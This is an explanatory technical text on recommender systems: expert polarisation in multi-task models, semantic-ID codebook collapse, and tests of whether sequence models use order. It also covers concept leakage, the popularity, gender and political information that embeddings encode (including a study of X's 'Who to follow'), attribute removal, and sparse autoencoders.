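A ranker that predicts clicks, likes and comments could use one shared network for all of them, but what improves one prediction can harm another. *Modeling Task Relationships in Multi-task Learning with Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts* (2018) proposed sharing several sub-networks, called experts, among all the tasks (the actions to predict). Each task also has a gate, a small learned component that decides how much each expert contributes. Task k then works from a weighted sum:

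f_k(x) = Σ g_ki(x) × f_i(x)

Here f_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_ki(x) is the share that task k's gate gives it. The shares are positive and add up to 1. Training is meant to lead related tasks to share experts and conflicting tasks to use different ones.

The same formula can stop some experts from learning. For a single task, the slope of the error with respect to expert i's output is

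g_i × (slope of the error with respect to f)

The share therefore multiplies every update that the expert gets from that task. If one expert has a share of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the second gets updates 99 times smaller, other things being equal. It improves more slowly, which makes the gate less likely to use it.

The gate also adjusts more slowly once it gives one expert most of the weight. With two experts, the effect on f of a small change to the gate's score for the first expert is g_1 × g_2 × (f_1 − f_2), where g_1 and g_2 are the experts' shares. The product g_1 × g_2 is 0.25 when the shares are equal and 0.0099 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Other things being equal, the gate changes about 25 times more slowly in the second case, so an expert that gets ahead by chance early in training can stay ahead.

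The factor of 99 applies to plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each parameter's steps, which cancels much of the difference. An expert that gets little weight in one task can also learn from another task. An average share of 0.01 may mean that the gate gives that expert full weight on 1% of examples, which could be a sensible specialisation.

### Lopsided gates at YouTube

The YouTube ranker with the separate tower for position also used experts. Zhao and colleagues found that when they trained it on many machines, the gates had a 20% chance of polarising, which left some experts with almost no weight. Predictions were worse for tasks with polarised gates.

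The team applied dropout to the gates to fix polarisation. During training, the software set an expert's share to zero with 10% probability and rescaled the remaining shares to add up to 1. Suppose two experts have shares of 0.99 and 0.01, and the software drops each independently. In 9% of cases it drops only the first, so the second gets a share of 1 and full-sized updates. This raises the second expert's average share from 0.01 to about 0.1. The team reports that dropout eliminated polarisation in all its gates.

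A model can still work well when its tasks use the experts unevenly. In YouTube's model, the tasks that predicted satisfaction relied mostly on a few experts. In live tests, the version with four experts increased both engagement and satisfaction compared with a single shared network that used the same amount of computation.

### Three failures at Kuaishou

*HoME* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes problems with a mixture-of-experts model at Kuaishou, a short-video app with 400 million daily users. The model gave good results when the company adopted it, but for years afterwards every attempt to add more experts or layers failed. The team then looked inside the model and found three problems, the later ones appearing as it fixed the earlier ones.

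The first problem was expert collapse. The model had six shared experts, and in most cases every task's gate gave the sixth a weight above 0.98, even though its average output was about 100 times smaller than the others'. More than 90% of expert outputs were also zero. The experts used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and passes no gradient back through those zeros, so many parameters got little training.

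The shares exaggerate the sixth expert's influence. Suppose its output is 1, the others' outputs are 100, and its share is 0.98. It then adds 0.98 to the sum, while the other five together add 0.02 × 100 = 2. As with the gates on whole fields, a learned multiplier doesn't show influence unless one also knows the size of what it multiplies. But the five neglected experts still got very small updates, and no task's gate compensated for this.

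To fix this, the team rescaled each expert's outputs to have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. About half of the outputs were then negative, so the team also replaced ReLU with Swish, a smoother function that lets gradients through for most negative values. The two changes added hardly any parameters and raised GAUC by 0.11–0.24 percentage points on all eight reported actions. GAUC is AUC calculated for each user and then averaged, and Kuaishou regards a gain of 0.03–0.05 points as significant.

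The next problem, expert degradation, appeared when the team gave each task its own experts in addition to the shared ones. Each of the two shared experts ended up serving almost only one task. The shared experts were also nearly dispensable, since a version without shared experts or gates had 46 million fewer parameters and scored only 0.01–0.06 points lower on GAUC. By Kuaishou's own standard, though, the losses on clicks, forwards and follows may have been large enough to matter.

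The last problem was expert underfitting, in which some tasks made little use of their own experts. This happened to tasks with few positive examples, such as predicting that a user will add a video to a collection, while common actions can have 100 times as many. A rare task's own expert learns only from that task, whereas a shared expert learns from every task that uses it. Relying on the shared expert may work better when examples are scarce, so little use of a task's own experts doesn't by itself prove that training went wrong.

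The team's remedy for degradation was to limit which tasks could use which experts. It put the tasks into two groups, one for watching and one for interactions such as likes and comments, and gave each group its own experts alongside some that all tasks shared. For underfitting, it added self-gates, which give an expert's output an extra path to the next layer, and feature gates, which let each expert scale its inputs up or down. The results for clicks show how much each change contributed:

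| Version of the new model | GAUC for clicks | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All experts open to all tasks | 69.65% | 203 |
| With task groups | 69.83% | 202 |
| With task groups and self-gates | 69.89% | 205 |
| With feature gates as well | 69.98% | 292 |

The task groups gave the largest gain without adding parameters. In principle, the gates could have learned the same division by giving some experts a share near zero, but they didn't during ordinary training. Adding experts to the new design also steadily improved its accuracy, which suggests that the added experts were useful.

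In live tests, the full model increased total play time by 0.64% in Kuaishou's main single-column feed and by 0.74% in the Lite version of the app. These gains are for the whole redesign, so they don't show how much came from bringing idle experts into use.

### Balanced experts and accurate predictions

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the payments company Ant Group also addressed polarisation in *Bagging-Expert Network for Multi-Task Learning*. Their model, BEnet, gives each expert and gate a different random selection of features, fixed before training. When only one expert receives a user's travel history, for example, the model would lose that information if the gates ignored that expert.

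Their formal definition of polarisation is too broad. It requires that some expert's share tends to zero for every input, but the expert can differ from one input to the next. A model that used one expert on weekdays and another at weekends would count as polarised, although both experts would be useful. To describe an idle expert, the definition would have to require that the same expert's share tends to zero for every input.

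They compared BEnet with an ordinary mixture of experts, with and without dropout:

| Average AUC | Ordinary | With dropout | BEnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress, France | 0.7977 | 0.7992 | 0.8103 |
| AliExpress, Spain | 0.8053 | 0.8108 | 0.8143 |
| Company's own coupon data | 0.7821 | 0.7806 | 0.7848 |

Dropout reduced accuracy slightly on the coupon data. On the Spanish data it produced the most even shares of the three methods, but BEnet predicted better, so evenness is an unreliable measure of how well a model uses its experts. BEnet also has an attention mechanism that the ordinary models lack, so reduced polarisation may explain only part of its advantage. The company deployed BEnet after it beat the existing system in a live test, but that system was a different type, so the test doesn't show how much polarisation had hurt performance.

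### Item codes that go unused

Semantic IDs, the short codes some recommenders use to represent items, can fail in a similar way. Items with similar content are meant to have overlapping IDs, according to *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023).

The usual method, residual quantisation, builds the ID in levels. Each level has a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors. The software finds the vector nearest to the item's embedding, records that vector's position in the list, subtracts the vector from the embedding, and repeats this with the remainder at the next level. For example, if an item's embedding were the single number 7.3 and the first codebook contained 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry would be 5, leaving 2.3. If the second codebook contained −2, 0 and 2, the nearest entry would be 2. The item's ID would be "second entry, third entry", and an item at 7.1 would get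 the same ID. Three levels of 256 entries each allow about 16.8 million different IDs.

In codebook collapse, most items are assigned the same few entries. Suppose every item's value lies between 1,000 and 1,010, and the codebook starts with the numbers 1 to 256, so the nearest entry to every item is 256. In the basic method, training moves only the entries assigned to items, so it moves that entry towards 1,005 and leaves the other 255 unchanged.

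*Do Multilingual Encoders Produce Language-Consistent Semantic IDs?* (2026) reports that in the first training runs, every item got the same first-level code, and the later levels used about 45 entries each. That left roughly 2,000 possible IDs out of 16.8 million. The text embeddings all shared one dominant direction, so the first level recorded what the items had in common. The problem wasn't clearly visible in the training loss.

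Collapse can also be partial. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) found that a standard method, RQ-VAE, used only 512 of 4,096 entries at the first level, leaving 87.5% idle, but used 3,377 at the third level. Two modified versions used all 4,096 at the first level.

Most repairs spread the items out or bring unused entries back into use. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* starts the codebook from clusters in the data, so each entry starts near some items. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023), which describes codes for ranking videos, resets unused entries at every training step to the embeddings of randomly chosen videos. *S²GR* (2026) penalizes uneven use and entries that are too similar. The final version in the multilingual study subtracted the average embedding from every item's embedding and recycled unused entries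 at every step.

That study also shows why counting active entries isn't enough. Two of its versions used all 256 first-level entries, but the one that used them more evenly had a collision rate of 50%, compared with 4.3% for the other. A collision occurs when different items get identical full IDs. The levels in the more even version were highly correlated, so the later codes added little to the earlier ones.

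Using more of the codebook doesn't reliably improve recommendations either. *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) tested four ways of making codes on three data sets. A penalty that encouraged diversity raised evenness at the first level by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed NDCG by at most 0.002. An idle entry is sometimes just spare capacity, but a collapse like the one in the multilingual study leaves too few IDs to tell the items apart.

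### Whether a sequence model uses the order of a history

Sequence models read a user's past actions in order, because someone who has just bought a camera may want a memory card next. To test whether a trained model uses the order, one can shuffle each user's history and measure how much accuracy drops. If it does not drop, either the model has failed to use the order or the order contained little useful information.

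Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, ran this test on 15 public data sets. They trained two sequence models on intact histories, then shuffled the histories only for the test. For SASRec, which uses an attention mechanism, some of the results were:

| Data set | Change in NDCG | Overlap of top-ten lists |
|---|---|---|
| 30Music (songs) | −92% | 0.12 |
| ML-20m (films) | −61% | 0.12 |
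| Steam (games) | −12% | 0.59 |
| RetailRocket (shopping) | −2% | 0.47 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | +5% | 0.37 |

The overlap is the number of items recommended both before and after shuffling, divided by the number recommended in either case. An overlap of 0.37 means that the two ten-item lists share about five items. On Yelp, then, shuffling the order replaced nearly half of the recommendations without making them less accurate.

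To examine the data without a model, the researchers counted rules of the form "item B often comes directly after item A" before and after shuffling. Nearly all of these rules disappeared in 30Music, but only 54% did in RetailRocket, which suggests that many of RetailRocket's rules arose by chance. The researchers concluded that RetailRocket, Steam, Yelp and two data sets of visits to places, Foursquare and Gowalla, have weak sequential structure.

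On Foursquare, GRU4Rec recommended exactly the same items before and after shuffling. SASRec was far more accurate on the same dataset, and its recommendations did change, so GRU4Rec's insensitivity to order is partly due to the model itself.

The effect of shuffling users' histories also depends on how researchers filter the data. For a data set of video-game reviews, shuffling cut SASRec's NDCG by 38% when the researchers kept only users and items with at least five interactions, but by 6% when they removed only users with fewer than two. The looser filter keeps more short histories, which have little order to disrupt.

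A cleaner way to separate the model from the data is to test several models on the same data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Sequence*, compared SASRec with four recommenders built on a small language model, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters. They trained each model once on intact purchase histories and once on shuffled ones, then tested both versions on intact histories. Training on shuffled histories changed NDCG as follows:

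| Model | Scientific products | Electronics | CDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | −7.9% | −7.2% | −4.0% |
| TALLRec | −0.2% | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| LLaRA | +2.7% | +1.5% | +9.4% |
| CoLLM | +2.3% | +2.8% | −0.3% |
| A-LLMRec | +3.4% | −1.8% | −1.3% |

SASRec's drop in accuracy shows that the order of purchases contained useful information, at least for the first two categories. The language-model recommenders mostly failed to use it, even though their prompts listed the purchases with numbers and dates. When the researchers shuffled the histories only at test time, SASRec again lost much more accuracy than the others.

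Kim and colleagues built another recommender, LLM-SRec, on the same language model. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a few small added layers and the embeddings of two markers in the prompts, partly to make LLM-SRec's user embeddings match SASRec's. LLM-SRec's accuracy fell 5–7% when it was trained on shuffled histories, so it had learned to use order. It was also more accurate than all the other models. On these three categories, it beat them even when it was trained on shuffled histories and they were trained on intact ones, which suggests that order explains only part of its advantage.

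### Named slots that carry other information

Some engineers try to control what a network represents by naming its internal values. A concept bottleneck model first predicts values for concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a video is funny, and then predicts the outcome from those values alone. People can inspect these values and correct any that are wrong. The design assumes that the "funny" value contains only information about whether the video is funny.

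Suppose viewers click on every video that is funny or short and on no others. Half of all videos are funny and, independently, half are short, but the engineers provide only one slot, "funny". Training could settle on these values:

| Video | Value in the "funny" slot | Rounded | Click? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| Not funny, short | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| Not funny, long | 0.1 | 0 | No |

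The rounded value is always correct, so a test of the slot's accuracy finds no fault. But the difference between 0.3 and 0.1 also tells the next layer whether an unfunny video is short. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible prediction from the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

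Someone who knew only whether each video was funny could predict 75% of the outcomes correctly. The model gets 100% right, so the leakage is 25 percentage points.

Leakage also means that correcting a concept can make the prediction worse. If a reviewer replaces 0.3 with the true value, 0, the model no longer has any sign that the video is short and will probably predict no click.

Rounding the slot before passing it on would remove the leak here but reduce accuracy to 75%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this as imposing an ad hoc bottleneck. When the list of concepts is incomplete, engineers have to accept lower accuracy, add concepts, or let other information through. An openly labelled extra channel at least lets reviewers see that the named concepts aren't the whole explanation.

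*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found leakage both when the two stages train together and when they train one after the other. Leakage can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant to the outcome. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses this to test for leakage. Starting with the concepts whose true values correlate least with the outcome, it checks whether the model's predicted values predict the outcome better than the true values do. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on information theory, which they validated mainly on synthetic data.

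These demonstrations involve classifiers, so we can't tell from them how much leakage a deployed recommender would have, but the conditions for leakage are common in recommenders. Designers may name a table of embeddings for the topics it represents, but training adjusts its rows to predict clicks. The rows can therefore come to record how popular each topic is, just as an item's learned constant can encode its past click rate.

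## What user and item embeddings encode without being told

Matrix factorisation, one of the simplest recommenders, shows how training fills embeddings with information that nobody specified. It gives every user u a vector p_u and every item i a vector q_i of the same length, and its prediction is their dot product:

predicted response = p_u · q_i = p_u1 × q_i1 + p_u2 × q_i2 + …

Write r_ui = 1 if the user clicked on the item and 0 if not. Training reduces the squared error, (r_ui − p_u · q_i)², and each step changes the item's vector by

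change in q_i = rate × (r_ui − p_u · q_i) × p_u

The user's vector changes by the same rule with p and q swapped. If a user clicks on an item that had a low score, the item's vector moves in the direction of the user's. Two items with the same audience get similar updates, so they end up with similar vectors even if the model has no description of either.

### Six users and five videos

Suppose users 1–3 of a small video site click on videos A and B, users 4–6 click on C and D, and everyone clicks on E. The table below shows how many users clicked on both videos in each pair, and its diagonal shows how many clicked on each video.

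| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The list (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) has eigenvalue 12. Row A gives 3 + 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, and row E gives 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 × 2 = 24, which is 12 × 2. The videos have 3, 3, 3, 3 and 6 clicks, so this list is proportional to their popularity.

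The next eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 6. It puts A and B on one side, C and D on the other, and E in the middle. Nobody labelled these groups, and the model's only data about the videos is who clicked on them.

The other three eigenvalues are zero. A model with d coordinates gets the lowest squared error by keeping the d directions with the largest eigenvalues. With one coordinate, the best model predicts 0.5 for A–D and 1 for E for every user. Those are just the videos' click rates, and they leave a total squared error of 6. A second coordinate removes the error entirely:

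| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Users 1–3 | 1 | 1 |
| Users 4–6 | 1 | −1 |
| Videos A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Videos C and D | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Video E | 1 | 0 |

For user 1, the prediction is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 for video A and 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0 for video C.

If users 1–3 happen to be women and users 4–6 men, the sign of the second coordinate gives every user's gender, although the site never collected that information. If the first group instead has two women and one man, and the second has two men and one woman, the sign gives the right gender for four of the six users.

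### Why single coordinates need not mean anything

In the table above, one coordinate stands for popularity and the other for group. But rotating every vector by 45 degrees gives a different table with the same predictions:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Users 1–3 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Users 4–6 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Videos A and B | 0 | 0.71 |
| Videos C and D | 0.71 | 0 |
| Video E | 0.71 | 0.71 |

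User 1's prediction for A is still 1.41 × 0.71 = 1. The first coordinate now measures a taste for C and D, the second a taste for A and B, and neither measures popularity.

This works for any rotation. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so

(R p_u) · (R q_i) = p_uᵀ RᵀR q_i = p_u · q_i

Rotation also preserves the length of each vector, so an L2 penalty doesn't favour one rotation of the embeddings over another. The random starting values largely determine which one training reaches. In a deep ranker, the first layer's weights can undo a rotation, so the embeddings can be rotated there too without changing the predictions. An L1 penalty or the Adam optimiser treats each coordinate separately and can favour some rotations, but neither makes a coordinate correspond to a human concept.

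To learn what an embedding contains, researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted sums of coordinates. The popularity direction still exists after the rotation, but it now lies halfway between the two axes.

### Popularity in the leading direction

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, looked for the popularity direction in matrix factorisation and two graph-based models, each trained on three real data sets. They used the table of predicted scores for all users and items, which stays the same when the embeddings are rotated. Its leading singular vector corresponds to the leading eigenvector in the example. They compared this vector with the items' interaction counts using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. The similarity was above 0.98 for every model, data set and loss function.

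That number should be compared with a baseline. In the five-video example, the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which contains no information about popularity, already has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the click counts. Clicks in real catalogues are much more uneven. If there are 3,000 items and the g-th most clicked item has 1/g as many clicks as the top one, the uninformative list's similarity falls to 0.12, so 0.98 is strong evidence on data like that.

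Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for data in which clicks fall with rank as 1/g^α. For α above 2, the similarity is at least

√((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)), where ζ(α) = 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + …

This gives 0.89 for α = 3. But an α above 2 means a single item gets more than 61% of all clicks. In Douban, one of their data sets, the most popular fifth of items account for 86.3% of interactions. The measurements are therefore better evidence about real catalogues than this form of the theorem is.

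Matrix factorisation gave that same fifth of Douban's items more than 99.7% of the recommendation slots. Some concentration would occur even with perfect predictions. If every user has a 60% chance of clicking on one hit and a 40% chance of clicking on some niche video, a list with room for one item always shows the hit. Lin and colleagues attribute the amplification to the dominance of the leading direction. Shorter embeddings have less room for other directions, which is why the one-coordinate model gave every user the same predictions. The model also learns the leading direction fastest, so the bias is worst early in training and then declines.

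To counter this, they added a penalty on the size of the leading singular value. They report less popularity bias and better recommendations on seven data sets, which suggests that the models had been using the popularity direction too heavily.

### Gender in viewing and listening histories

*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) tests whether user vectors reveal gender. Its recommender, MultVAE, compresses the films a user has rated, or the tracks a user has played, into one vector and predicts further choices from it. MultVAE never receives the user's gender. The researchers froze the trained model, then trained a probe, a small model that predicts an attribute from embeddings, to guess each user's gender.

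The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of women and the share of men it classifies correctly, was 70.7% on MovieLens-1M and 71.7% on a set of music-listening records, compared with 50% for guessing. Its ordinary accuracy was 69.2% and 70.3%. Calling every user male would have scored higher, because men make up 72% of the film users and 78% of the music users. Ordinary accuracy alone would therefore have made it look as if the vectors contain nothing about gender.

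In the music data, the probe may have predicted gender partly from how much people listened, as well as from what they listened to. The men had played 153 of the sampled tracks on average and the women 101. Comparing men and women with equally long histories would separate the two effects.

### Why deleting a feature leaves its proxies

A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about something the model was not given. Several weak proxies can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a site has equal numbers of women and men, and a user has watched ten films, each with an audience that is 60% female. Each film multiplies the odds that the user is a woman by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the ten choices are independent within each gender, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. Real viewing choices are correlated, so the evidence accumulates more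 slowly, but a long history can still reveal a lot about a user's gender.

Deleting the gender feature from such a site's model leaves all ten films in the user's history, and it may not even affect accuracy. The gender feature was dispensable in the Bilibili team's MovieLens model, for example, but information about gender could still enter through the user embeddings.

Embeddings also carry proxies for attributes such as gender from one team to another. A vector computed from a listening history can't contain more information about gender than the history does, but its compact form makes that information easy for other models to use. *Evaluating Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Models* reports that podcast vectors predict users' gender. Another team that deliberately dropped gender from its model can bring it back by using those vectors as features.

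### What removal costs

To remove an attribute, engineers have to act on the embedding itself. Ganhör and colleagues trained the recommender together with a gender predictor and reversed the predictor's gradient, the technique that YouTube tried for display position. Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders*, extended the method to remove gender and age together. In both studies, the researchers trained a fresh probe after the removal:

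| Study and data | Gender recovered before | Gender recovered after | Change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganhör and colleagues, films | 70.7% | 57.2% | −4.5% |
| Ganhör and colleagues, music | 71.7% | 60.9% | −2.4% |
| Escobedo and colleagues, films | 69.8% | 57.1% | −2.4% |
| Escobedo and colleagues, music | 67.0% | 52.8% | −3.3% |

The fresh probe matters because the predictor used during training misses some of the remaining information. Ganhör and colleagues found that the predictor's accuracy fell closer to chance than the fresh probe's did. A more powerful probe might recover still more. The figures are also noisy. The 57.1% for films has a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five test groups.

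Ganhör and colleagues argue that most of their model's accuracy loss came from their choice of stopping point. They kept the version with the least gender information, which appeared late in training, after the recommender had begun to overfit. An ordinary model trained for equally long was no more accurate. A company that removes gender information would still lose accuracy, though, because it could otherwise stop training at the most accurate point.

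Removing one attribute may leave others almost untouched. When Escobedo and colleagues removed only age from the film vectors, a probe still recovered gender with 69.3% balanced accuracy. On the music data, removing age barely increased the error in predicting age. They suggest that these users' listening habits had little to do with their declared ages, in which case the vectors contained little about age to begin with.

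### Decoding an attribute and using it

A successful probe shows that an embedding contains an attribute, but the model may not use it. The dot product shows why. Let w be a direction of length 1 that orders users by some attribute, such as political leaning. Every score then splits into two parts:

p_u · q_i = (p_u · w) × (q_i · w) + the contribution of all other directions

The user's position along w is p_u · w, and the item's is q_i · w. If all the candidate items have the same position along w, the product of the two positions adds the same amount to each item's score, so their order doesn't change. A probe that examines only user vectors can't detect this.

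A model can also use an attribute without changing what people see. A small shift in scores may leave the same ten posts at the top, or re-ranking may undo it. Decoding, use and effect on the feed are therefore separate claims, which need separate tests:

| Claim | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute can be decoded | A probe predicts it for users who were not in the probe's training data | Compare with guessing, with shuffled labels, and with a probe that gets only simple facts such as activity; take the labels from an independent source |
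| The model uses it | Removing or changing the direction changes the predictions | Do the same to unrelated directions that account for as much variation; check the removal with a fresh probe |
| Its use changes what people see | Randomly assigned users get feeds from the intact or the altered model | Keep every other stage of the system the same, and compare the final feeds |

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender uses the information its embeddings encode. They trained a matrix factorisation model on fashion purchases without product descriptions. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active units, and found six units that responded mainly to women's clothing. Multiplying these units' activity by 1.5 raised the share of women's items in 50 users' recommendations from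 53% to 54%, and halving it lowered the share to 52%. In a list of 50 items, one percentage point is half an item. The opposite shifts suggest that the model uses this information, but changing six unrelated units by the same factors would show how much any disturbance moves the share.

### Political leaning on X

*Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about political leaning. The study examines "Who to follow", the panel in which X suggests accounts. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded more than 2.5 million of these suggestions.

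X doesn't publish its users' embeddings, so the researchers reconstructed them. They took the scoring formula and the embedding length of 256 from the company's papers, then fitted vectors for 26,509 accounts to the recorded suggestions and to data on which accounts follow each other. On held-out data, the reconstruction distinguished suggested accounts from other friends of friends with an AUC of 0.70. Simple rules, such as suggesting the accounts with the most followers, scored below 0.5.

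For 8,249 of the accounts, they had an estimate of the owner's position on a left–right scale. They searched the embedding for the direction that correlated best with each attribute:

| Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Left–right position | 0.887 |
| Interest in news | 0.848 |
| Popularity | 0.730 |
| Age | 0.562 |
| Gender | 0.384 |

A search over 256 coordinates always finds some correlation, even with meaningless labels. For 8,249 accounts, the correlation expected by chance is about √(256/8,249), or 0.18. When the researchers shuffled the labels 10,000 times, only 1% of the correlations were above 0.194. Chance therefore explains very little of the 0.887 correlation. Age and gender don't explain it either, since accounts' positions along the left–right direction correlated only weakly with their positions along the age and gender directions.

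The left–right labels are a bigger problem because they were estimated from which members of parliament an account follows, and the researchers also used follow links to reconstruct the embedding. Using the same kind of data for both may explain some of the correlation. Rebuilding the embedding without links to politicians, or using survey answers as labels, would be a stricter test.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the recommender uses political leaning by removing the left–right direction from every vector, then finding and removing the next-best direction, until the remaining correlation with political leaning was no better than chance. The altered embedding was 20.6% less informative about which suggestions X had made. Removing the left–right information changed the suggested accounts more than removing any other attribute did. This makes it less likely that the change was a side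 effect of deleting directions, although the comparison would be stronger if the directions removed for each attribute accounted for equal amounts of variation.

The researchers used the altered embedding to compute 50 new suggestions for each account. The suggested accounts were more politically varied, by about half a standard deviation, but their posts covered nearly the same topics as before (a similarity of 0.948, where 1 means identical). These results don't show whether people would have followed the new suggestions as often.

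A dot-product recommender can still use political leaning after all linear information about it is removed, although the researchers argue that the removal effectively prevents this. Suppose left-wing accounts sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and right-wing accounts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No direction correlates with political leaning, because both sides average zero on each coordinate. Yet an account at (1, 1) has a dot product of 2 with others at the same point and 0 with every right-wing account, so all its top suggestions are left-wing.

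The study describes a reconstruction of an older system, and X has since replaced much of its recommender. Other work avoids reconstruction by training a new recommender on real data, which gives researchers full access to its vectors. *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems* (Faverjon and Ramaciotti, 2023) does this with records of content that people shared on Twitter and finds that some learned dimensions captured users' ideology. *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* (Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti, 2026) repeats the approach with nearly 40,000 X users and reports that data on what users shared and basic recommendation principles were enough to produce a left–right ordering independent of age and gender. These results support the general mechanism but don't show what X's current ranker contains.

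### What political audits can show

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, 2024) describes a six-week audit of X during the US presidential election. Left-leaning and right-leaning profiles both saw more accounts that shared their views and fewer that opposed them. We would expect this pattern from a recommender that uses political leaning, but it could also arise because the two groups follow different accounts. New accounts also saw a right-leaning selection by default. Because they had no history, the recommender had little from which to infer a leaning, so the tilt probably had another cause.

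*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that a For You feed amplified right-leaning content by 22.3% for left-leaning users and 24.5% for right-leaning ones, a difference that was not significant. The feed reduced left-leaning content by 17.0% for right-leaning users but hardly changed it for left-leaning ones. A system that simply matched people with their own side would have amplified left-leaning content for left-leaning users.

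PsyPost (2026) describes a seven-week field experiment by Widmer and colleagues with 4,965 US users of X in the summer of 2023, which found that the feed algorithm shifted users' political opinions to the right. The experiment tested the whole algorithm. To isolate the effect of left–right information, X would have to remove only that information for a random group of users and keep the rest of the algorithm.

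### Whether "unintended" is the right word

In the six-user example, a model that predicts every click correctly must score A above C for users 1–3 and C above A for users 4–6, so its predictions are enough to sort the users into the two groups. Any architecture that predicts the clicks perfectly must contain this information, so engineers who ask for accurate predictions are in effect asking for it too.

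Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that earlier research had led people to expect political information in any recommender that serves relevant content. They call the learning inadvertent because political leaning was not among X's design objectives. Even though such structure is foreseeable, it contradicts the designers' model if the engineers claim that their predictions depend only on the listed user features.

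With real data, though, accurate prediction may not require all the information that training leaves in the vectors. On the music data, Escobedo and colleagues reduced the recovery of gender to close to chance, while NDCG fell by 3.3%. A company might consider that loss too large, but the result shows that a fairly good predictor can contain much less information about gender than ordinary training produces.

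The word "unintended" fits popularity amplification better. Any good predictor would reflect that some items are more popular than others, but the extra concentration Lin and colleagues measured depends partly on embedding length and training time, which engineers usually choose to save memory or avoid overfitting.

EU data protection rules, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe them, forbid processing that reveals people's political opinions unless they explicitly consent. If the rules cover profiles that nobody designed, many existing AI systems may be breaking them. If they don't, a platform could search its own embeddings for a political direction, use it to target advertising, and still comply.

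## Finding and changing concepts inside a trained recommender

A probe can only find an attribute that someone has thought of and has labels for. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an embedding as a few active units, needs no labels, so researchers use it to list what a recommender's embeddings contain. They then try to name the units, and they raise or lower the units' activations to see how the recommendations change.

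### How a sparse autoencoder works

Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, describe the classic version. An encoder takes a vector x from inside the recommender, such as an embedding of 64 numbers, and computes a longer list h of unit activities. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from those activities:

h = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = W′h + b′

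Because of the ReLU, each unit is either off or positive. Each unit has its own direction in the embedding space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active units, each multiplied by its activity. Training leaves the recommender unchanged and minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |h_j|

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is an L1 penalty on activities, which pushes most of them to zero.

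For the site with six users and five videos, two units are enough to rebuild all five video embeddings. One unit points towards A and B, the other towards C and D, and E activates both. If the embeddings rotate, the units' directions rotate with them, so each video still activates the same units.

The result also depends on how many units the engineers allow. Suppose they add a third unit and fix the length of every direction at 1. Representing E with the first two units takes two activities of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41λ. A unit pointing in E's direction can represent it with a single activity of 1, for a penalty of λ. Training therefore tends to give E its own unit, and the other two stop responding to it, even though the recommender hasn't changed.

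The penalty also makes rebuilding slightly inaccurate. For video A, the best activity is 0.71 − λ/2, not 0.71. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents RecSAE, a method that avoids this shrinkage by keeping the eight largest activities and setting the rest to zero. RecSAE also uses an extra loss term to train units that would otherwise never become active.

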